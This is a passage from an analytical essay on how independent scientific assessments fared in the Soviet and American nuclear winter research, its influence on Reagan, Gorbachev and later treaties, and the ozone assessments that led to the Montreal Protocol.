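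The Soviet study had almost no independence in its data and little in its modelling. It also lacked the third kind of independence, because its sponsor's acceptance of the result was unsurprising. As evidence about the amount of smoke, the study was close to the copied confirmation in the opening example. It was somewhat stronger evidence about what a given amount of smoke would do, because results from a three-dimensional model could have contradicted those of the American model, which represented the atmosphere as a single column of air.

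### The factor-of-three error

Optical depth measures how much light a layer of smoke removes from a direct beam. If the optical depth is τ, the fraction of the beam that gets through is e^(−τ), which is about 11% at an optical depth of 2.2, 5% at 3 and 0.1% at 7. Extinction optical depth includes both the light that particles absorb and the light they scatter out of the beam, while absorption optical depth includes only the light they absorb.

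Aleksandrov and Stenchikov misread the TTAPS team's figure for optical extinction as a figure for absorption, and they treated dust as if it were smoke. Their model therefore had an average absorption optical depth of 7 instead of the corrected 2.2, and practically no sunlight reached the ground.

This probably affected how long the cold lasted more than how cold it became at first. Once the sky is nearly black, extra smoke cannot darken it much. When the Computing Centre later simulated the 100-megaton attack on cities, with an optical depth of 3, it got the same 15°C average cooling as for 10,000 megatons, but temperatures recovered in about 90 days instead of a year.

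Western scientists repeatedly pointed out the mistake, but the Soviet correction did not appear until the second half of 1985. Stenchikov made it with P. Carl of the East German Academy of Sciences. They lowered the optical depth to 2.2, started the smoke in a narrower belt and let rain wash some of it out. Average cooling in the Northern Hemisphere now peaked at 8 to 10°C and ended after 50 to 70 days, depending on how high the smoke began. Because they changed several assumptions together, the correction accounts for only part of the difference from the earlier results. Central North America, eastern Europe, Scandinavia and Siberia still cooled by 20 to 40°C at worst.

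#### How much smoke was in the Soviet model?

Robock and colleagues say that the 1983 simulation used 150 million tons of smoke. The CIA put the figure at roughly 700 million tons. Gouré cites Michael MacCracken, a climate modeller at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, who judged the error equivalent to putting about 1,000 million tons into the air.

A rough calculation explains much of this disagreement. Aleksandrov and Stenchikov started from an optical depth, so converting their figure to tons depends on how much light each gram of smoke absorbs. They spread the smoke evenly north of latitude 12°N, an area of about 202 million square kilometres. Dividing the smoke's weight by this area gives the grams above each square metre, and dividing the optical depth by that number gives the required absorption per gram. The last row repeats the calculation for the TTAPS smoke at the corrected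 optical depth.

| Estimate | Smoke (million tons) | Optical depth | Smoke overhead (grams per square metre) | Absorption needed (square metres per gram) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robock and colleagues | 150 | 7 | 0.74 | 9.4 |
| CIA | 700 | 7 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| MacCracken, cited by Gouré | 1,000 | 7 | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| TTAPS smoke, error corrected | 225 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.0 |

The CIA's figure and the corrected one imply equally absorbent smoke, so the TTAPS smoke comes to about 700 million tons once the error is included. MacCracken's figure implies slightly less absorbent smoke. For 150 million tons to have the same effect, each gram would have to absorb almost five times as much light as in the CIA's case, and only nearly pure soot could do that.

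Robock and colleagues may therefore be counting soot alone, as they do in describing their own later simulations with 150 million tons. Tarko puts soot at about 30% of the smoke, so the soot would weigh much less than the smoke as a whole. This explanation is plausible, but the published accounts neither confirm it nor rule it out. Whichever figure is used, the simulated smoke absorbed about three times too much light.

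#### Why the correction made so little difference

The corrected results appeared in two English-language publications, and later Soviet writing mostly ignored them. In November 1985 Nikita Moiseyev, Stenchikov's superior at the Computing Centre, was still telling reporters that average temperatures would drop by 15 to 20°C and that darkness would last about a year. An ecological study from the same institute took the movement of smoke from the 1985 work but kept the 1983 temperatures. Gouré attributes this selective use to propaganda. Because of the selective use, anyone comparing published Soviet and American forecasts could easily find agreement with a result that one of its own authors had since revised.

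### What Soviet scientists added

The TTAPS model had no ocean, so it could not show whether heat from the sea would keep the continents from freezing. Aleksandrov and Stenchikov ran the first three-dimensional simulation of nuclear winter, with an ocean whose temperature could change, and found severe cooling over land even so. Their error weakened this finding, but the corrected run still showed deep cold in continental interiors.

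In 1984 the Soviet scientists let the winds in their model carry the smoke, which put it ahead of similar American simulations. The smoke spread into the Southern Hemisphere, as some American scientists had suspected it might. The model still had far too much smoke, so it also produced a temperature drop of about 50°C in central Africa.

Georgi Golitsyn and Alexander Ginzburg, of the Institute of Atmospheric Physics in Moscow, started from dust storms on Mars. Dust in a Martian storm absorbs sunlight, which warms the air and cools the ground, as soot would on Earth. They described this with a simple model that had one temperature for the atmosphere and another for the surface. Golitsyn had studied Martian storms for years, so this part of the work drew on Soviet expertise. However, they took their smoke estimates from Crutzen and Birks, and the TTAPS research had also grown out of Martian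 dust observations, made by American spacecraft. Evidence from Mars can support the idea that a dark layer cools the ground, but it can't be used to estimate how much soot a burning city would produce.

Kirill Kondratyev and his colleagues had more data of their own. They examined temperatures during the atmospheric nuclear tests of the late 1950s and early 1960s and attributed 0.3°C of cooling to the explosions, chiefly through nitrogen dioxide, which absorbs sunlight. Scaling this up to a 10,000-megaton war, they predicted cooling of about 10°C without counting smoke. This was a very large extrapolation from a small change, but neither the evidence nor the proposed cause came from TTAPS. *Climatic implications of nuclear war according to an one-dimensional model* (Kondrat'ev, Moskalenko and Gusev, 1985) also used a separate model.

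Some Soviet scientists shared the Western criticism. At a joint meeting in Moscow in August 1984, the climatologist Mikhail Budyko said there had been too much duplication and called for independent methods. He proposed checking the theory against seasonal temperature differences, a century of climate records and prehistoric mass extinctions. This undermined Moiseyev's position at the same meeting that the simulations were essentially right and that scientists should move on to other problems.

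More independent work followed. Ginzburg's *The "nuclear winter" theory development in the works of G.S. Golitsyn* lists a series of Soviet papers from 1988 on how smoke from burning materials absorbs and scatters light, the kind of measurement Sagan had requested five years earlier. Modelling also continued, although Gouré had suggested in 1986 that it might have run its course. In *Numerical modeling of nuclear winter* (1987), Ganopol'skii and Stenchikov studied how the upper ocean would cool and how the climate would recover.

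Some of the better confirmation came from inside the United States. MacCracken, who worked at a laboratory that designed American nuclear weapons, got results similar to the Soviet ones in 1983 with a similar model. Robock and colleagues report that short simulations with NCAR's circulation model then supported both sets of results. *Climatic effects of nuclear war*, by the TTAPS group, likewise concluded that later work with more powerful models tended to confirm the group's approach. These studies were not wholly separate, and they still relied on an assumed quantity of smoke. But NCAR's model was not derived from the one used in Moscow, and a weapons laboratory had little institutional reason to favor the theory.

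### The international study and the milder estimates

From 1984 Soviet and Western scientists also worked on ENUWAR, a joint assessment of the environmental consequences of nuclear war organised by the international Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE). Participants met in Leningrad, Paris, Toronto and Essex, and produced one volume on physical and atmospheric effects and another on ecology and agriculture. The six editors of the atmospheric volume included Crutzen, Turco, Ackerman and MacCracken, but nobody from the Soviet Union.

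The meetings exposed weak assumptions more effectively than separate publication had. In Paris in October 1984, American scientists presented calculations that fires outside cities would produce less than a tenth of the smoke previously assumed. Moiseyev agreed there that the amount of soot was the hardest problem. The Computing Centre's ecological study forecast that a war in July would kill all vegetation in the Northern Hemisphere. After heavy criticism from Western scientists, the SCOPE committee decided that the study deserved only minor consideration at best, but the Computing Centre published it unaltered.

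SCOPE still warned of possible mass starvation throughout the Northern Hemisphere and in central Africa, because a nuclear war would damage the climate and destroy the systems that grow and transport food. Smaller temperature changes did not remove this danger, since even modest cooling can ruin a harvest.

In 1986, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider of NCAR published milder climate estimates in *Foreign Affairs*, giving more weight to the heat stored in the oceans and to rain removing smoke. *Red Star*, the Soviet military newspaper, attacked them by name and compared an average cooling of 14°C in the new work with 25°C in the old. Both men had earlier helped produce the NCAR results that supported nuclear winter. According to Ginzburg's bibliography, Thompson had also written a 1984 paper with Aleksandrov and Stenchikov. Their revision is therefore hard to dismiss as the work of longtime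 opponents of the theory. Gouré reports that Soviet scientists generally did not challenge the revised American calculations in private meetings, even while Soviet newspapers did.

By the late 1980s the two countries' research had partly merged. Golitsyn and MacCracken wrote reports together for the World Meteorological Organization in 1987 and 1988. Working together probably made the reports better, but it left fewer independent assessments to compare.

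### Current models and the dispute over soot

Climate modellers mostly stopped studying nuclear winter from about 1990 until the 2000s. In 2007 Alan Robock and others took it up again with a NASA model that had 23 atmospheric layers, reached 80 kilometres up and included a full ocean. They assumed that a war between the United States and Russia would produce 150 million tons of soot. The model could now properly simulate how soot rises through the atmosphere. The soot stayed in the stratosphere for years, so the climate effects lasted more than a decade. In 2019 a group that included some of the same researchers repeated the experiment with a finer, 66-layer model. Summer temperatures again fell below freezing over much of the Northern Hemisphere.

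These simulations support the prediction of large, lasting cooling if that much soot reaches the upper atmosphere. They also suggest that the models of the 1980s underestimated how long the cold would last, because they could not simulate sunlight lifting the soot above the rain. The same researchers studied a war in which India and Pakistan exploded 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs over cities. In their simulation, 5 million tons of soot lowered the average global temperature by more than 1°C, and several other climate models gave very similar results.

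The models are less independent than their number suggests. If they all begin with the same 5 or 150 million tons of soot, their agreement is evidence about how the climate would respond, but not about whether the fires would produce that much soot. Aleksandrov and Stenchikov's study had the same weakness.

Robock and colleagues cite the fires in San Francisco in 1906 and Hiroshima in 1945, which they say sent smoke into the stratosphere, and recent forest fires that scientists have observed doing so. But by some estimates, the Siberian fires of 1915 released 20 to 40 million tons of smoke and cut the region's August sunlight by 35% without appreciably affecting average surface temperatures. That comparison also has problems, because Golitsyn and Ginzburg later argued that the burned area was ten times smaller than reported, and forest smoke differs from the smoke of burning cities.

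In 2018 researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, another American weapons laboratory, simulated the fires in the India-Pakistan case and calculated that too little soot would rise high enough to cause a nuclear winter. Robock and Toon answered that the team had modelled an area with too little fuel to create a firestorm. In a 2025 report on the environmental effects of nuclear war, the US National Academies found important gaps in knowledge, including about fires and the smoke they would produce.

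Robock (2010) notes in *Nuclear winter* that nobody can test the complete theory in the real world. Researchers can still narrow the uncertainty by measuring how much burnable material cities contain, how urban fires spread and how high their soot rises. Robock and colleagues list all three as open questions and say they have been unable to get money for this work from either the US Department of Energy, which makes the country's nuclear weapons, or the Department of Defense, which might use them.

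## Whether nuclear winter findings changed American and Soviet policy

The theory reached the leaders of both countries despite doubts about the soot. Robock and colleagues argue that it helped to end the nuclear arms race. They write that President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, accepted the findings and took the first steps towards cutting their arsenals in 1986. Since 1990 the world's stock of nuclear weapons has fallen to less than a sixth of its former size. In their view, the collapse of the Soviet Union cannot explain why the race stopped, because the Soviet Union lasted until 1991.

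The argument that nuclear winter findings changed policy combines three claims: that leaders knew about nuclear winter, that the knowledge influenced them, and that it caused the arms treaties of 1987 and 1991. There is good evidence that they knew, some evidence that the knowledge influenced Gorbachev, less that it influenced Reagan, and very little that it caused either treaty.

### What the two leaders said

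In a *New York Times* interview of 12 February 1985, Reagan said that many reputable scientists thought a nuclear war might have no winner, because "we would wipe out the earth as we know it". He recalled that a volcanic eruption in the 1800s had brought snow in July, and asked what a whole nuclear exchange would do if one volcano could do that. He said the nuclear winter that scientists had been describing was "possible".

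Gorbachev's best-known statement on nuclear winter came much later, in 2000, when he told the journalist Mark Hertsgaard that Russian and American models had shown it would be extremely destructive to all life on Earth, and that this knowledge "was a great stimulus to us". He had been more restrained in an August 1994 interview, which the historian Vladislav Zubok quoted in *Boston Review*. He said that taking charge of the nuclear button had not felt dramatic, because he already knew how much destructive power the country had accumulated. "And I knew the report on 'nuclear winter'," he added.

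Both of Gorbachev's remarks are recollections from years after he left office. They are good evidence that he knew of the theory, but weaker evidence of how it affected his decisions.

### How the findings reached the Kremlin

Velikhov, the physicist who promoted the Soviet research, had unusual access to people in power. The CIA reported in December 1984 that he claimed to have personally briefed Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko, Defence Minister Dmitry Ustinov and Nikolai Ogarkov, a former chief of the General Staff. The agency had only his word for the briefings but believed that Soviet leaders had heard about the theory. It had seen no significant interest from the Soviet military and said the leaders' private views were "not known". By the time Gorbachev took power in March 1985, Ustinov was dead, so Velikhov's own connection to Gorbachev probably mattered more than these briefings.

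Velikhov also chaired the Committee of Soviet Scientists for the Defense of Peace Against the Nuclear Threat, which members of the Soviet Academy set up in 1983. The American physicist Frank von Hippel worked with its leaders as chairman of the Federation of American Scientists, a private group that campaigned for arms control. In March 1983 Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to shoot down nuclear missiles. According to von Hippel (2013), in *Gorbachev’s unofficial arms-control advisers*, the committee first wrote to its American colleagues to ask whether they still thought such defences futile. The Americans replied that they did, and visited Moscow that November.

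By then Sergei Kapitsa, one of Velikhov's deputies, had appeared on American television from Moscow to discuss nuclear winter. The visitors did not yet know that Velikhov was one of Gorbachev's advisers. After his first summit with Reagan, in Geneva in November 1985, Gorbachev brought Velikhov and another of the committee's leaders, the space scientist Roald Sagdeev, into his inner group. This gave the nuclear winter findings an unusually short route to a head of government. But the same scientists were also advising Gorbachev on missile defence and nuclear testing, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one message.

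### How Washington used the theory

American officials and strategists mostly fitted nuclear winter into views they already held. Rueter and Kalil's 1991 review of the debate, *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter*, found that both hawks and doves responded ideologically. Hawks argued that the danger called for limited strikes, modernised weapons that would do less environmental damage, and missile defences. Doves used the same findings to argue for arms control, disarmament, or relying only on the threat of mutual destruction. A smaller group in the centre was more flexible.

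The Defense Department acknowledged that nuclear winter was possible. In March 1985 Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger sent Congress a report on the climatic effects of nuclear war, which *Nature* covered under the headline "Pentagon says yes, it may happen, but 'so what?'" Rueter and Kalil note that the department still wanted large warheads, such as those for the MX missile, and still planned to attack cities. They also list several notable books on nuclear strategy from 1989 and 1990 that never discuss nuclear winter, including Weinberger's memoir of his years at the Pentagon.

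Historians disagree about how much this reception matters. Knoblauch (2014), in *H-Diplo Article Review*, summarises Lawrence Badash's conclusions that nuclear winter was plausible but did little to shape policy, and that the Reagan administration used it to argue for deterrence and even for SDI. Rubinson (2014), in *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter*, argues that historians have dismissed the theory too readily and that it did influence the American debate over nuclear weapons. Both can be right, since Sagan warned tens of millions of television viewers about nuclear winter but Congress largely ignored it.

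The influence of the nuclear winter findings on Reagan is hard to judge because he disliked nuclear weapons before he learned of the theory. His speech proposing SDI, which called for making nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete", came seven months before Sagan announced the theory to the public in October 1983. The theory may have strengthened his dislike but cannot have caused it.

### What propaganda did to the finding

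Soviet officials promoted nuclear winter heavily abroad, which made it easy for Washington to discount their scientists' work. According to the CIA, Moscow mainly targeted the international scientific community, hoping to reach Western voters and politicians through it. Foreign scientists sometimes arrived at a conference to find that their Soviet hosts had already drafted its final report. From August to October 1984, Soviet foreign broadcasts and press releases mentioned nuclear winter about once a week. Many cited American and British news reports, which gave the impression that people everywhere were confirming the theory independently.

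The claims also went far beyond the calculations. In April 1984 Aleksandrov told a Soviet press agency that even a 100-megaton war would cause a nuclear winter, and that a nuclear war of any size would wipe out humanity or reduce it to a level "lower than prehistoric". The CIA reported that Soviet scientists privately acknowledged errors that made their results more severe, but repeated the official position in public. Western scientists who knew this were amazed at the dishonesty.

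The CIA's assessment explicitly left open whether the theory was correct, but concluded that Soviet interest in it was mainly political. An official who read it could therefore set the Soviet results aside without considering the physics. The assessment hurt the credibility of the Soviet confirmation more than that of the theory, since only two months later Reagan said nuclear winter was possible. The confirmation might have been most useful for showing American leaders that Soviet leaders were worried, but it could not do so because Washington regarded it as propaganda. Soviet media never discussed why the government opposed deep cuts in its own missiles despite its alarm about nuclear winter.

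Propaganda also made it harder to get better evidence. The Soviet government publicly maintained that scientists had already proved the theory, so joint experiments could only embarrass it by pointing to milder effects. Some Soviet scientists had wanted such experiments, but the CIA believed that higher authorities had vetoed them.

Soviet citizens who took the warnings seriously got into trouble. Knoblauch, drawing on Rubinson's research, describes how Vladimir Brodsky and the Moscow Trust Group, an unofficial peace movement, held demonstrations to publicise nuclear winter as a threat that transcended ideology. The authorities tried Brodsky for "aggravated hooliganism", and he was in prison in 1985 when a joint Soviet-American doctors' organisation won the Nobel Peace Prize for its campaign against nuclear war. Rubinson argues that the regime became alarmed once people used the theory against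 Soviet policies as well as American ones.

### The forecast of December 1984

The CIA expected no change in Soviet nuclear weapons policy "solely as a result of Nuclear Winter research", partly because it thought the evidence was not yet convincing. More important, Soviet leaders could see no sign that the United States was changing its own weapons programmes in response to the theory. Each government was therefore looking for changes in the other's weapons programmes as evidence that it took the theory seriously, and neither found any.

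Soviet military doctrine was another obstacle. It emphasised massive pre-emptive strikes, and if the theory was right, such a strike would be suicidal even without American retaliation. The CIA predicted that Soviet officials would respond by demanding a standard of proof so high that probably nobody could meet it. The agency suggested watching for practical signs that the Soviets accepted the theory, such as civil defence planners stockpiling food for about a year instead of 30 days.

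Part of this forecast soon proved wrong. The CIA had expected Moscow to keep resisting substantial cuts in its large land-based missiles, but for the Reykjavik summit of October 1986 Gorbachev authorised a 50% cut in Soviet intercontinental missiles, including the heaviest. The condition the CIA thought most important, a change in American weapons programmes in response to nuclear winter, had still not been met, but the Soviet leadership had changed.

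### Why Gorbachev wanted to disarm

Zubok portrays Gorbachev as learning no more about nuclear weapons than he had to. He had risen through agricultural policy and had little contact with nuclear questions before 1980. A minister who discussed SDI with him in 1987 recalled that Gorbachev took no interest in the technical details of missiles. During a simulated nuclear attack, he refused to press the button even for training.

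This inexperience could have made the findings either more or less influential. A leader with no attachment to nuclear doctrine could accept a frightening finding without the resistance the CIA had predicted. But he was also unlikely to have studied the models closely, and may have taken from them only a general sense that nuclear war would end everything, which he could have got from many other sources. Soviet leaders had agreed among themselves since the 1970s that nobody could win a nuclear war, yet they had continued to build weapons.

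Zubok gives most weight to Gorbachev's plans for reform. Gorbachev wanted to move resources from the military to the civilian economy, and he told colleagues that the Soviet Union would lose another round of the arms race because it was already at the limit of its capabilities. In April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze later said the disaster "tore the blindfold from our eyes". Soon after the explosion, Gorbachev told former president Richard Nixon that a weak country could slowly kill its enemy by setting off all its nuclear weapons on its own territory. Supporters of the nuclear winter theory had made a similar argument about self-destruction, but Zubok traces Gorbachev's version to Chernobyl.

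It is still plausible that nuclear winter influenced Gorbachev. He said it did, his advisers included the theory's chief Soviet promoter, and Shevardnadze recalled in 1999 that scientists' warnings of nuclear disaster had helped convince the leadership that disarmament was necessary. Knoblauch summarizes Rubinson as concluding that the theory may have given Gorbachev one more reason to disarm, in addition to the failing economy, and this seems about right.

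### The treaties of 1987 and 1991

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty eliminated all 2,611 American and Soviet land-based nuclear missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Moscow had reason to want the treaty because American Pershing missiles in Western Europe could reach Soviet targets within minutes. In the summer of 1986, a group of Soviet military experts proposed trading the Pershings for the Soviet SS-20s.

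SDI was the main obstacle to an agreement. At Reykjavik, Reagan and Gorbachev nearly agreed to abolish nuclear weapons, but Gorbachev insisted that Reagan give up testing missile defences in space, and Reagan refused. In February 1987 Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to stop making disarmament conditional on SDI. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, newly released from internal exile, argued publicly that SDI would fail on its own. Gorbachev dropped the condition, and he and Reagan signed the treaty that December.

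Von Hippel credits scientists with helping to bring this about, but through their work on missile defence. Richard Garwin, an American physicist, explained the weaknesses of SDI to Soviet colleagues. In 1983 Velikhov, an expert on powerful lasers, led a critical review of Soviet proposals for laser defences. In 1984 a group under Sagdeev and the military historian Andrei Kokoshin reported that countermeasures would be much cheaper than a Soviet copy of SDI. After Gorbachev took power, the Soviet Union phased out most of its programmes within about two years. Scientists in both countries had reached a conclusion unwelcome to their own weapons builders, and one government acted on it. That makes missile defence a better example than nuclear winter of restraint following scientific agreement. Zubok is more cautious about the scientists' influence, noting that the recommendations of Velikhov's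 commission on a Soviet SDI remain unavailable and that SDI worried Gorbachev throughout 1986.

Von Hippel's account of the treaties does not mention nuclear winter, and their terms don't reflect it. Sagan had suggested that 500 to 2,000 warheads might be enough to trigger a nuclear winter, depending on their size and targets. The 1987 treaty eliminated a class of missiles defined by range, which has little to do with how much smoke their warheads would produce. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 cut deployed strategic warheads by about half, but left far more than Sagan's threshold. About 4,000 nuclear weapons are still deployed worldwide, by Robock and colleagues' count. Fear of nuclear winter could have made Gorbachev more eager to sign a treaty even if it didn't affect the terms, but nobody has produced a document from the negotiations that shows this.

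UN News' *‘Nuclear weapons do not make us safer’* (2026) reports that the last treaty in the series that began with START expired in February 2026 without a successor, leaving no binding limits on American and Russian strategic weapons.

Nuclear winter research has had a clearer influence on countries without nuclear weapons. Robock and a colleague presented their work to diplomats from more than 100 countries at intergovernmental conferences in 2013 and 2014. Many of the diplomats learned for the first time that a distant nuclear war could ruin their own countries' harvests. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. It now has 75 parties, none of which has nuclear weapons.

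### The United Nations panel

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted to create a panel of 21 scientists to study the effects of nuclear war, the first UN study of its kind since 1988. Ireland and New Zealand drafted the resolution. The UN General Assembly's *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024) records 136 votes in favour, three against and 29 abstentions. France, Russia and Britain voted against. China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote in favour, and India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan abstained. The United States had abstained in committee, according to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* (2024), and recorded no vote in December.

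The Guardian's *UK says it voted against UN nuclear war panel* reports that Britain explained its vote by saying the "devastating consequences" of nuclear war were already well known. If so, a government can accept that nuclear war would be devastating and still keep its weapons, and a more precise estimate of the soot is unlikely to change its mind.

The panel has to examine the physical and social effects of nuclear war at local, regional and planetary scale, from the first days to decades later. Its subjects include climate, radiation, health, farming and the world economy. It can commission new studies, including modelling, so it could re-examine the dispute over how much soot burning cities would produce. Members serve in a personal capacity. *Secretary-General Announces Members of Independent Scientific Panel on Effects of Nuclear War*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists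 Georgi Stenchikov, co-author of the 1983 Soviet simulation, and Manvendra Dubey of Los Alamos, the laboratory whose 2018 study found too little soot for a nuclear winter. It also lists Zhao Wuwen of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons. The panel is writing a joint assessment rather than separate ones, but agreement among these three would be hard to dismiss as the work of one camp.

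The panel first met in September 2025, under the Mexican physicist Ana María Cetto. One of her deputies is Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki. The Nation's *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* (2025) reports that he hopes to influence nuclear states "through the power of science". In April 2026 the panel consulted diplomats, scientists and campaigners in New York, and UNODA scheduled a working session in Geneva for September. The panel is due to report to the General Assembly in 2027. According to the doctors' group IPPNW (2026), the World Health Organization also has a mandate to update its own study of the health effects of nuclear war, which is more than three decades old.

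## Ozone depletion and the Montreal Protocol

The dispute over the ozone layer set the United States against its allies in the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union. The two were the largest producers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. The Soviet Union, a smaller producer that planned to expand, also took part in the negotiations. American and European scientists assessed the danger separately for about ten years without bringing their governments much closer to a treaty on CFCs. The governments signed one in 1987, after a joint assessment had largely replaced the separate ones. Although ozone is the best-known success of scientific agreement, it is therefore an awkward case for anyone who favours separate assessments.

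### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, asked what happened to CFCs after they escaped into the air. CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. They drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms, and the chlorine (Cl) attacks ozone (O₃) in two steps:

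Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a more stable compound, such as hydrogen chloride.

CFCs also stay in the atmosphere for a long time. Scientists in 1987 put the average lifetime of CFC-11 at 65 years and of CFC-12 at 130 years. If everyone had stopped releasing CFC-12 that year, half of what was already in the air would have remained after about 90 years. Governments that waited for proof of damage would therefore have to live with the damage for generations.

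### Ten years of national studies

The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. The European Community took weaker steps in 1980, capping its capacity to produce CFCs and cutting their use in spray cans by 30%. When treaty talks began, each side proposed roughly what it had already done. The Americans and their partners wanted a worldwide ban on CFC spray cans, while the Europeans wanted a cap on capacity, which would have cost them little because their factories were running below capacity. European producers also had more trade to lose. In *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991), the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, reports that they exported about a third of their output, while American companies sold nearly all of theirs at home.

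In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued use of CFCs would eventually destroy 7.5% of the ozone layer. In 1979 it raised the figure to 16.5%, with half the loss occurring in the next 30 years. Jacobs (1980), in *New assessments of ozone depletion*, contrasted the Academy's estimate with the view in a British government report that such estimates were of doubtful significance because scientists understood ozone depletion so poorly. The Academy lowered its estimate to 5–9% in 1982 and to 2–4% in 1984.

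Americans who wanted controls cited the Academy, and Europeans who opposed them cited the British report. After 1982 opponents of controls could cite the Academy as well. A European official who had watched the American estimate double and then fall by at least three-quarters could reasonably decide to wait for the next estimate. The Belgian modeller Guy Brasseur compared the official reports of the period and found that the opinions in them sometimes "sharply differed", according to the study's abstract.

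The studies were less independent than their conclusions suggest. They used similar one-dimensional models and the same laboratory measurements of how fast the chemicals react. New measurements of those reactions caused much of the change in the Academy's estimates. The British and American scientists disagreed less about the calculation than about how much weight a government should give it, and another national study could not settle that.

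The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) already had its own committee on the ozone layer, which considered the new American and British reports in Paris in November 1979. But the committee summarised other people's assessments, and governments kept citing the originals.

### The 1985 assessment

Robert Watson, an atmospheric chemist who managed ozone research at NASA, set out to replace the competing reports with a single one. *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, which NASA organised with the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), UNEP, the European Commission and other agencies, appeared in early 1986. It filled three volumes and involved about 150 scientists from 11 countries. WMO had published an international assessment in 1981, as the chronology from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) shows, but the new one had more authors and sponsors and covered far more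 of the science.

The scientists reported that atmospheric concentrations of CFC-11 and CFC-12 had nearly doubled since 1975. By Benedick's account, they calculated that emissions at the 1980 rate would eventually reduce average global ozone by about 9%, with larger losses in some seasons and at some latitudes. This was well below the Academy's highest figure. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson, who studies environmental policy, argues that the assessment mattered because it was too authoritative for either side to ignore. Negotiators could still disagree about what to do, but it was harder for them to make scientific claims that contradicted the assessment.

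The assessment did not compare the treaty proposals. At talks in Vienna in February 1987, the American delegation presented calculations that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had made with a single simplified model. Other delegations could not judge whether the calculations were reliable because nobody had run the same proposals through another model. European and American delegates left with quite different predictions. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, feared that governments would use the disagreement "as an excuse for doing nothing".

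### The Würzburg comparison

UNEP brought seven scientists to Würzburg in West Germany on 9 and 10 April 1987. Four were American, and the others came from Belgium, Britain and Norway. According to UNEP's *Ad Hoc Scientific Meeting to Compare Model Generated Assessments of Ozone Layer* (1987), the EPA wrote nine scenarios, from a partial freeze on two gases to a worldwide freeze on all the important ones. The modellers ran some or all of these scenarios on five models, using the same assumptions about emissions and about other gases such as methane, so any differences in the results had to come from the models.

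The models projected that the world would lose 6.1% to 10.2% of its ozone by 2050 under a freeze on CFC-11 and CFC-12 if a fifth of developed-country use escaped it. Under a true worldwide freeze at 1990 levels, the projected loss was below 2%. The size of the loss therefore depended much more on the treaty than on the model. The scientists called the choice of scenario the largest single uncertainty in the studies.

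They also warned that the narrow spread did not mean the results were accurate to within about 30%. The models treated chemistry and radiation in similar ways, so one mistake could shift all the results together. One of the five models was a simplified version of another, and nobody had adequately checked any of them against the real atmosphere.

The comparison still had a large political effect. When negotiators met in Geneva at the end of April, Tolba told them that nobody could now oppose controls on grounds of scientific dissent. UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) records that representatives of European CFC producers questioned the EPA's growth forecasts and its estimate of CFC use in developing countries. The EPA's representative thought that growth in those countries was probably higher than forecast. The argument had moved to economics, and the delegates no longer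 needed to settle whose model of the stratosphere was right.

No Soviet scientist had been at Würzburg, and Japan complained that it had not received an invitation. But a Soviet delegate, Vladimir Zakharov, chaired the scientific working group in Geneva that reviewed the results and generally endorsed them. His group also agreed on each chemical's ozone-depleting potential, which is the damage a kilogram does compared with a kilogram of CFC-11. Multiplying this value by the amount produced gives a rough measure of each chemical's contribution to ozone depletion.

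| Chemical | Ozone-depleting potential | Production in 1985 (million kg) | Equivalent in CFC-11 (million kg) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 1.0 | 440 | 440 | 40% |
| CFC-11 | 1.0 | 340 | 340 | 31% |
| CFC-113 | 0.8 | 160 | 128 | 12% |
| Halon-1301 | 10 | about 10 | 100 | 9% |
| Methyl chloroform | 0.1 | 550 | 55 | 5% |
| Halon-1211 | 3 | about 10 | 30 | 3% |
| CFC-22 | 0.05 | 210 | 10.5 | 1% |

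Halons, bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers, made up about 1% of the weight but about 12% of the potential damage, and their production was growing fast. The European Community's proposals applied only to CFC-11 and CFC-12, and the table shows why that would not have been enough. The values were also useful in diplomacy because the treaty let a country count its CFCs together, weighted by the damage they do, so it could cut the ones it needed least. That helped Japan, whose electronics companies depended on CFC-113 for cleaning circuits.

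### The hole over Antarctica

While the modellers were calculating losses for the middle of the next century, ozone was already disappearing over Antarctica. Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey had been measuring it from the ground at Halley Bay, where October ozone had fallen by roughly 40% by the early 1980s. They first suspected their instrument and delayed publication. Their paper appeared in *Nature* in May 1985, two months after governments had signed the Vienna Convention, a general agreement to cooperate on ozone that set no limits on CFCs. Japanese scientists had also recorded low ozone at their Syowa station in 1982, but few people noticed.

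NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had been measuring ozone since 1978, but its data-processing software had flagged the very low Antarctic readings as probable errors. NASA scientists later rechecked the readings and found that they were real and that the loss covered an area about the size of the United States. They published this confirmation in August 1986. It did not depend on shared data or a shared model, because a ground instrument and a satellite had measured the loss in different ways for agencies of different governments. None of the models in use had predicted the loss.

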